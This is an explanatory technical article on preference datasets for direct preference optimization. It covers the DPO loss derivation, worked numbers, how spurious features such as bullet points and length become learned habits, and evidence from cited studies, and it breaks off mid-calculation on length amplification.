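# Preference datasets for DPO: biased, context-bound and contradictory labels

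## What does DPO learn from a pair of answers?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

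The label on a pair records which answer won, but not why. Suppose the winner was more accurate, but also longer and more neatly laid out. The pair doesn't show which of these differences led to the label, so DPO may unintentionally train the model to write long answers. Labels can also contradict one another, and a correct label can become wrong when the rules for the assistant change.

DPO belongs to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers of open models still rely on it. The team behind LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models, used SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning at all, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a DPO stage too, and lists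 Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the earlier open-weight models that had one. In *Olmo 3* (2025) DPO sits between SFT and reinforcement learning. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the reasons for its survival: it costs less than methods that generate fresh answers during training, it works where no program can check an answer, and it leaves a better starting point for reinforcement learning than SFT alone. (Companies with closed models publish less about their recipes, so this is mostly evidence about open ones.)

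### How people make a preference dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the result of three draws: a prompt, then two answers to it, then a label for the two answers. LLM-jp-4's developers, for example, drew most of their prompts at random from the SFT data and sampled four answers to each from the SFT model. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, then gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 for its usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided the highest score was above 6 and the two scores were at least 2 points apart. The smaller model's dataset contains 154,561 of these pairs. Each pair's label reduces the judge's assessment of six qualities to one bit, which records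 only which answer scored higher.

A choice at any of the three steps can bias the outcome. The prompts determine which situations the labels cover, and the effect of changing the mix of prompts is hard to predict. For example, when the Olmo 3 developers raised the share of coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks fell.

A label carries information only about features in which the two answers differ, so the way developers generate answers limits what the labels can measure. Movva and colleagues show this with two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, sampled with a lot of randomness, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse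 values, and they differ in substance. Curci and colleagues also point out that if one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any mannerism more common in the first model predicts the label, whatever the quality of the answers.

The label depends on the rater. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting, and text from models similar to themselves. Human preferences vary by setting. Movva and colleagues estimate that in HH-RLHF, a dataset labelled by paid annotators, answers that engage with a violent or illegal request have a win rate 14 points lower than answers that refuse. Among visitors to LMArena, a public website, refusing instead lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points. Both figures hold length constant.

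Six datasets recur in research on these problems, and their labels have quite different origins:

- **HH-RLHF**, from Anthropic: human annotators chose between two answers for helpfulness or for harmlessness.
- **UltraFeedback**: an LLM judge graded answers from a varied pool of models.
- **HelpSteer**, from Nvidia: human annotators supplied the labels. The edition described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) spans diverse tasks and languages.
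- **LMArena**: members of the public voted between two models' answers to their own prompts.
- **MultiPref**: 227 human annotators, four to each comparison. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, count 30,847 individual judgments on 10,461 comparisons after removing ties. It is one of the few public sets that record which annotator gave which judgment.
- **Dolci**, the preference data of Olmo 3: for many pairs nobody judged the answers at all. The developers took the chosen answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a small model of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B). The version for chat models adds pairs labelled by a GPT judge.

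Developers reuse and mix these sets freely. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), for instance, describes a Hebrew model whose developers started with an existing mixture of nearly 300,000 pairs. Reused data keeps any biases the original raters had.

### From preferences to a loss

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how they arise. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that only the difference between two scores affects who wins:

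P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The model allows for random error by raters, but not for a preference that they all share and that is unrelated to quality.

RLHF and DPO start from the same aim, which is to find a language model π that maximises

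average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of answer y for prompt x, and the average runs over prompts in the data and answers sampled from π. The reference model π_ref is the frozen starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the same sampled answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

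For a single prompt this objective rearranges into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), with π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the solution: the reference model, with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

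r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities under two language models. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, put the model in training in the place of π_opt, and ask for the model that makes the observed labels most probable. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

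loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, so the loss is −log σ(margin), averaged over the dataset.

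### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47.

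For this pair, a training step changes the model in proportion to

β · σ(−margin) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

where ∇ marks the direction in which the model's weights must move to raise the quantity after it. The step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−margin), here 0.38, is the gradient weight. It is large for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round and shrinks toward zero for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight a model could degenerate.

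| Situation | β | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Win probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The pair above | 0.1 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both answers less probable | 0.1 | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Wrong order | 0.1 | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
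| The pair above, larger β | 0.5 | +2 | −3 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before training, yet the loss is the same as in the second row, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites experiments in which DPO did lower the absolute probability of chosen answers, while that of the rejected ones fell further. DPO pushes the chosen answer's probability up, but the same weights produce both answers, so pushing the rejected answer's probability down can also lower the chosen one's.

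The last row shows the effect of β. With β at 0.5 the model has little left to learn from this pair, while at 0.1 it still has much to learn. The values used in practice vary widely. The LLM-jp-4 developers used 0.5, the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) gives 0.1, and Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, built their main comparison on values from 0.01 to 0.04. At 0.01, a margin of 0.5 requires a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some implementations divide that sum by the answer's length, so their β values are not comparable with the others. For a model with 4 billion parameters, training with the best combination of β and learning rate that Mahadik and colleagues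 tried produced a model that would beat the SFT model in an estimated 73% of comparisons, while the worst combination left the model worse than when it started.

### What the label leaves out

A DPO training step uses the text of two answers, their probabilities, and a label for which one won. The label doesn't record why that answer won, so any difference between the two, such as correctness, politeness or length, could explain it. The step makes the whole winning text more probable relative to the losing one. What the model generalises from thousands of these steps depends on which differences keep appearing in the winning answers, including spurious features that predict the label but that nobody meant to reward.

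*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of the derivation above. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate, independent properties such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, each property adds its own term to the trained model's log-probabilities. A property that merely correlates with the labels also adds a term, whether or not anyone intended the model to learn it.

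Collecting more labels cannot separate a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality. Ferrara and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model so that each annotator has a personal bias toward some attribute, such as a formatting style. They prove that adding a constant to the true reward of every answer with the attribute, and subtracting the same constant from every annotator's bias, leaves the predicted probability of every vote unchanged. We can therefore learn from the votes whether one annotator leans further toward the attribute than another, but not whether the attribute is good or everyone is biased in its favour. Ordinary DPO has no term for bias, so it treats the whole preference for the attribute as reward.

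A low loss also does not show that the model has learned to write better answers. For each of five model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues selected the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. On chat benchmarks, those settings had an average regret of 0.62, where 0 is the best configuration tried and 1 the worst. The mismatch arises partly because β changes the scale of the loss, but agreement between loss and benchmark scores was erratic even among runs with the same β. They do not trace the mismatch to biased labels, so the result is only a warning that a model can fit the labels well without writing better answers.

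Sometimes the maker of a pair knows the reason for the label. The Dicta-LM developers noticed that after reading a long web-search result in another language, their model would continue in that language. They sampled answers with an added instruction to finish in Hebrew (or English), deleted the instruction, and used the results to build preference pairs. The intended lesson was clear because they had created the difference deliberately, but most pairs in large datasets aren't made this way.

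### Reward models, and what carries over from them

Much of the evidence on biased preferences comes from reward models, the separate scoring models used in RLHF. A reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on the same preference pairs as DPO, with almost the same loss, −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where r is the network's output instead of a log-ratio. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model toward higher scores. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers.

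Findings about the labels carry over easily to DPO. If length predicts the winner in a dataset, it does so whether the dataset is used for DPO or to train a reward model. A finding that a reward model gives high scores to some feature is weaker but still useful evidence. The same labels would favor that feature under DPO, but DPO can only act on them by changing the probabilities of text, and the effect may be stronger or weaker. Some studies find that language models discover odd answers during reinforcement learning that a reward model overrates. These findings transfer least, because standard DPO never scores an answer outside its dataset.

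Movva and colleagues note that reward models can predict which answer a rater will prefer without showing why. DPO doesn't show why either. Reward models' predictions are also far from perfect. They were tested on seven datasets from which most questions with an objectively correct answer had been removed, and labels on subjective questions are noisy. The models reached an average AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

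Moving between the two methods also requires care because the derivation of the DPO loss assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities over answers, which real networks cannot. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then settles on the closest reward it can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. In their example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a toy model with one adjustable number can make A more probable only by making B less probable. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, which A usually wins, DPO makes A more probable and B, the best answer, less probable, and the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens because of how often the dataset's makers happened to collect each comparison, even though the labels follow the true rewards exactly as the Bradley–Terry model prescribes.

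## How does an incidental feature of the answers become a learned habit?

Suppose that after DPO a model puts bullet points in nearly every answer, even to questions that weren't in the training pairs. The training must have raised the probability of a feature that many texts share, not just the probability of particular texts. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens, using a model simple enough to solve with algebra.

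### Core and spurious features

Describe each answer by a list of numbers φ(x, y), one per feature: how accurate it is, say, or how many bullet points it has. A log-linear model gives every answer a probability proportional to e^(θ · φ(x, y)), where θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Training can change only the weights. If the reference model has the same form, with weights θ_ref, the normalising constants cancel (as Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO), and the margin on a pair becomes

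margin = w · Δφ, with w = β(θ − θ_ref) and Δφ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)

So w starts at zero, and the DPO loss is −log σ(w · Δφ). This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the differences between two answers.

Moya and colleagues call a feature causal, or core, if it determines how good an answer is. They call it spurious if rewriting the answer to change only that feature would not change raters' preferences. The margin is then the sum of a core part and a spurious part, w_c · Δφ_c + w_s · Δφ_s, and ideally training would leave w_s at zero.

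### Two routes to a spurious weight

As long as margins stay between −1 and 1, σ(z) is within 0.02 of the straight line ½ + z/4. With that approximation one can solve for the weights at which training settles. For one core feature and one spurious feature, they satisfy

S_cc w_c + S_cs w_s = 2μ_c
S_cs w_c + S_ss w_s = 2μ_s

and therefore

w_s = 2(S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / (S_cc S_ss − S_cs²)

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average differences between winner and loser in the core and spurious features. S_cc and S_ss are the averages of the squared differences. S_cs is the average product of the two differences, which is positive if the answer with more of the core feature usually has more of the spurious one too. The table gives the result for some made-up values, with S_cc = S_ss = 1.

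| Situation | μ_c | μ_s | S_cs | w_c | w_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners have more of the spurious feature, no correlation with the core one | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Correlation, but winners and losers have equal amounts on average | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Winners have exactly as much more as the correlation implies | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Winners have more than the correlation implies | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

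In the top row, the feature is more common among winning answers, so it predicts the label directly. Moya and colleagues call this mean spurious bias. The second row shows correlation leakage, where the feature gets a weight only because it is correlated with the core feature. Leakage can favour the feature, but here the weight is negative, so the model would learn to avoid it. In the bottom row both effects occur, and the core feature loses some of its weight to the spurious one.

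Their theorem is that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or S_cs is nonzero, which means it is nonzero unless the two effects cancel exactly, as in the third row. They cancel in the textbook case, where every label follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that depends only on core features, and the trained model has access to all of those features. Logistic regression with enough data then recovers the true weights, and the true spurious weight is zero. So a fully trained log-linear model won't rely on bullet points, for example, just because they correlate with accuracy. The feature must carry information about the label beyond what the core features supply.

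In real datasets, an incidental feature often does help predict the label. Raters may like the feature, contrary to the assumption above. A reader's comment on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of raters who label by what looks good at a glance. Looking good is then the best available predictor of the label, so it gets nearly all the weight. The model being trained may also be unable to judge part of what makes an answer good, such as whether a long proof is valid, and so use a proxy. Or the label may depend on which model wrote the answer.

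A spurious weight can also grow early in training, because the first step changes each weight in proportion to μ alone. In the third row, it starts growing half as fast as the core weight. Later steps bring it back to zero, but a short run may end before then.

### Why more pairs from the same source don't help

The averages μ and S depend on the prompts, the models that write the answers, and the raters. A larger sample from the same source gives more precise estimates of these averages, so the weights settle more precisely on the same wrong values. Moya and colleagues put a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best one for the situation in which people use it. The bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the situation of use, and does not depend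 on n.

The spurious weight does harm only if the statistics of the feature change between training and use. To a first approximation the DPO objective changes by ½ w_s · (μ_s in use − μ_s in training). If bullet points go on predicting good answers as well as before, relying on them costs nothing by this measure. (The measure concerns how well the model ranks given pairs. A model that writes its own answers can also produce much more of a feature than any training answer had, as an experiment below shows.)

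Moya and colleagues tested the prediction about sample size on a small neural network. They scrambled the input features, so the network had to learn to identify the core ones. They then reversed the correlation between spurious features and quality. The network ranked about 25% of the reversed pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

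They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality, but in the training data they correlated with it almost perfectly (0.99). The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. It evidently used price, distance and star rating too, or it would have chosen the better hotel less than half the time in the reversed test. Both experiments use synthetic data with correlations that the researchers built in, so they show that the mechanism operates outside the log-linear model, but not how strong it is in ordinary preference data.

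### Letting the generator decide the label

The most direct way to make the label depend on the writer is to have one model write every chosen answer and a weaker model write every rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give good reasons for doing this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning from pairs where even the chosen answer is no better than what it can already write, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. Imitating these chosen answers would be useless or harmful, but the difference between the two answers still points toward better ones.

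They first tested this on UltraFeedback, after removing answers from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Pairing the same answers with the rejected ones and training with DPO instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

The larger test used Tülu 3, a leading open recipe for post-training. Its preference data came from strong models and a GPT-4o judge, and the judging cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced all of this data with pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference training, 63.4 after training on the Qwen pairs and 63.0 after training on the original data. OLMo-2-7B-SFT scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and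 54.8 with its own preference data. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, so model size was a fair substitute for a judge.

The method's developers found some of its limits themselves. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and measured the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two of the datasets, in which the 72B model's answers were chosen over those of the 32B or the 14B, left the trained model worse than before. The developers also proved, for a simplified loss in logistic regression, that the student improves if the useful signal from the gap between its two teachers exceeds the noise from the teachers' errors. This noise is usually small because, with many dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's.

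In one of their experiments, they defined the "quality" of an answer as its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1, about the same as before training.

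The model went far beyond the better of the two answers, which supports the hypothesis. But DPO would have done the same if the extra heading had been an accident of data collection.

### What a single feature predicts

Curci and colleagues calculate how much an accident of this kind reveals about the label. Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's answers that have it, and p_r the share of the rejected model's. A one-feature classifier looks only at this feature. If exactly one answer has bullet points it picks that answer as the winner, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is

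P(only the chosen answer has them) + ½ P(both or neither have them)

The three possible outcomes (only the chosen answer has them, only the rejected one does, or the two are alike) have probabilities that add up to 1, so this equals

½ + ½ [ P(only chosen) − P(only rejected) ]

Adding P(both) to each term in the brackets turns them into p_c and p_r. If p_r is the larger, the classifier should pick the answer without bullet points instead, so in general

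accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently, but the formula holds without that assumption. For a yes-or-no feature, p_c − p_r is the mean difference μ_s, which connects the formula to the log-linear model.

Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%, independently. Only the chosen answer has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the rejected answer has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the two are alike in the other 38%. A classifier that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses at random when the two are alike, has an accuracy of 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75 without any information about quality.

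DPO would amplify this feature more than the 75% figure suggests. Suppose training could adjust only the weight on bullet points. Pairs in which both answers or neither have bullet points have a margin of zero whatever the weight, so only the other 62% of pairs matter, and in 90% of those the chosen answer has the bullet points. The loss is lowest when the modelled win probability for the bulleted answer is also 90%, which requires a weight of ln(0.56 / 0.06) ≈ 2.2. This weight is an implicit reward, β times a log-ratio, so training multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by e^(2.2/β). With β = 0.5 the factor is about 87, and a model that used bullet points in 30% of its answers will now use them in 97%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about five billion. Real runs stop well short of that, but they move towards a model that nearly always uses bullet points, even though only 80% of the chosen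 answers had them.

### Gaps that cancel in the total

A feature can be equally common in chosen and rejected answers across a dataset and still predict the label within each part of it. Suppose half the prompts ask for advice and half are maths problems. For advice, 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers use bullet points. For maths, the rates are reversed.

| Prompts | Chosen model | Rejected model | Classifier accuracy |
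|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Over the whole dataset, bullet points don't help the classifier. But a language model can easily tell maths from advice by the prompt, so it can learn to use bullet points for one and avoid them for the other. In the log-linear model, "has bullet points and answers a maths problem" is another feature, with its own mean difference.

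The kind of prompt sometimes also affects the labels. In HH-RLHF, the annotators' task (helpfulness or harmlessness) shaped both the prompts and which answers they preferred, as Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

Drawing the answers from a larger pool of models helps if no model always wins. The model that uses more bullet points then writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others. How accurately bullet points predict the label depends on the average gap between chosen and rejected answers, which may be close to zero. The gap has to average out within each kind of prompt, for the reason just given. A larger pool also doesn't help if better models generally use more bullet points, because the feature then follows quality across the whole pool.

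### Testing single pairs against many models

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. In that data, an LLM judge had ranked answers from many models. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with pairs from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. They used five model pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and trained for 1,000 steps of 128 answer pairs each.

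On four benchmarks of instruction-following, truthfulness and maths, the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best of them raised it by only 0.67. That dataset took its chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and its rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, two models that also supplied many of the pairs in Olmo 3's Dolci dataset.

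Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on seven benchmarks. The original data improved all six and always beat the data from the pair of Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, which made three of them worse. But the original data improved Mistral-7B-Instruct by only 0.52 points, and two of the other single pairs did slightly better. Tuning doesn't explain the results, since Curci and colleagues tried additional, lower learning rates for the single-pair data after finding that higher ones damaged the models.

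Two observations suggest that the models were learning mannerisms. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer the higher implicit reward. During training, it differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data and was higher for single pairs, although benchmark scores gained less. This is consistent with the model having found an easy shortcut, but it is weak evidence on its own. Replacing the answers also changed the gap in quality between them, and a larger gap makes pairs easier to rank even without a shortcut.

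In the other observation, a classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without checking any arithmetic. It used only 11 features of style, including bold text, lists and the symbols that mark a final answer, but not length, whose effect is a separate subject. Its AUC was 0.83 on an OLMo 2 pair whose answers were of similar length, and 1.00 on another pair chosen as an extreme case.

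Some of these markers could reflect real quality, since a weak model may fail to put its answer in the required format. Curci and colleagues reply that both models would use a marker if the task required it, but a model as small as 0.6 billion parameters may well not follow the instruction.

Their last experiment added generators but no judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and labelled the higher-tier model's answer as chosen. The table shows the average change in points over seven benchmarks.

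| Trained model | Original data, with judge | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

With the larger pool, three models recovered between a sixth and two fifths of the performance they had lost, and Mistral recovered none. Much of the gain was in instruction-following. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points there but lost about 3 points each in school maths and on one of the two coding benchmarks.

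This design should bring only a partial recovery, because top-tier answers are always chosen, bottom-tier answers are always rejected, and just the middle tier supplies both kinds. With the three pairings of tiers equally common, the average gap in any feature between chosen and rejected answers is still about two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers.

It is harder to explain why single pairs did so well for Geng and colleagues and so badly for Curci and colleagues. Curci and colleagues trained different, mostly smaller models and did not try the pair that had worked best in the earlier study, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. With the Gemma 2 27B and 9B pair, both answers may also have been much better than anything the trained model could write, a problem Geng and colleagues saw with the 72B model. Perhaps some pairs of models differ mainly in quality and others mainly in manner.

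A direct test would be to remove the mannerisms from a single-pair dataset and retrain. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the features that matter vary with the kind of prompt, and nobody can list them all in advance.

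## Why do longer answers win, and why does DPO lengthen them further?

Length is the easiest mannerism to measure, and Curci and colleagues call it the most prominent. Longer answers can win because raters favour length for its own sake, or because the extra text contains something useful. DPO then lengthens answers further because its loss sums over every token. Each cause needs a different correction, and correcting one can leave the others in place.

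### How much raters favour length

The MultiPref votes give a good estimate of how much human raters favor longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues count an answer as markedly longer if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. With ties removed, 58.7% of the judgments compare two answers that differ this much, and the longer one wins 73% of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about one point for the longer answer, since the log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99.

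The size of this advantage hardly depends on the length ratio used as the cutoff. It is 0.91 at a ratio of 1.25, 1.04 at 2, and 1.05 at 3, though only 21% of judgments qualify at 3. So an answer three times as long as its rival does little better than one 1.5 times as long. Some corrections discussed below assume instead that the advantage keeps growing with every extra token.

Reward models also learn to prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public set of human-ranked conversations. The chosen answer was longer in 59.78% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would be about as accurate as the reward models, which were right 56% to 64% of the time. When the researchers replaced each prompt with a random one from the data, so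 that neither answer fitted the question, accuracy stayed in the same range. Most of what the models had learned evidently didn't depend on the question. Some of it could have been a preference for general fluency, but their scores also rose almost linearly with length.

A length bias can also arise when no rater compares the responses. In the single-pair datasets of Curci and colleagues, length was a trivial shortcut for telling chosen from rejected responses in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but not in the OLMo 2 pairs.

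### How much of the extra length is information

The figure of 0.99 is not a pure measure of bias, since longer answers may deserve to win. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers the qualities that make an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by the answer's conditional entropy given the prompt (roughly, how much of the text the prompt does not already determine). This amount usually grows with length.

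They tested desirability and information mass separately, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. To vary desirability, they kept the entropy about the same and prompted for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or padded with loosely related detail. All of these lost clearly to GPT-4's ordinary answers. So did an ordinary answer repeated three times, which suggests that length alone did not determine GPT-4's judgments. To vary information mass, they asked only for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

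They also asked people to judge some of the comparisons, and repeated the comparisons with reference answers of similar length. To do this, GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and each test answer was compared with the reference from its own band. The table gives win rates in percent. "Length-controlled" win rates use the AlpacaEval benchmark's standard correction, which estimates the effect of length statistically and subtracts it.

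| Test answers | Humans | GPT-4 | GPT-4, length-controlled | Humans, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Humans disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, and the statistical correction made them look much better than people thought they were. Matching the lengths cut the detailed answers' lead among human judges by about half. The remaining lead can't be due to a large difference in length.

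This is decent evidence that longer answers contain information that readers want, but it doesn't show how much of that information is useful, because entropy measures the quantity of content and not its relevance. On a question about whether a tweet was offensive, for example, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a shorter one. The experiments vary only one part at a time, so they don't test whether the formula is right to add the two parts. GPT-4 may also judge its own writing leniently.

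Matching answer lengths also shows how much of DPO's measured gain comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 before and after DPO, which had lengthened the models' answers by 39% to 45%. Matching lengths reduced the gain in win rate but left most of it. The gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2 for the 7B model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70B model.

### From a slight skew to answers twice as long

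Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO amplifies length. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

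A rough calculation with the log-linear model shows why such a small skew matters. Suppose that length is the only feature. Let μ be the number of tokens by which winners exceed losers on average, and V the variance of answer lengths for a given prompt. The weight at which training settles is then w = 2μ/S, where S is the average squared difference in length within a pair. For two independent answers S is about 2V, so w ≈ μ/V. The trained model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(w · length / β). If lengths follow a bell curve, this moves their average by wV/β, and the variance cancels:

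extra tokens ≈ μ/β

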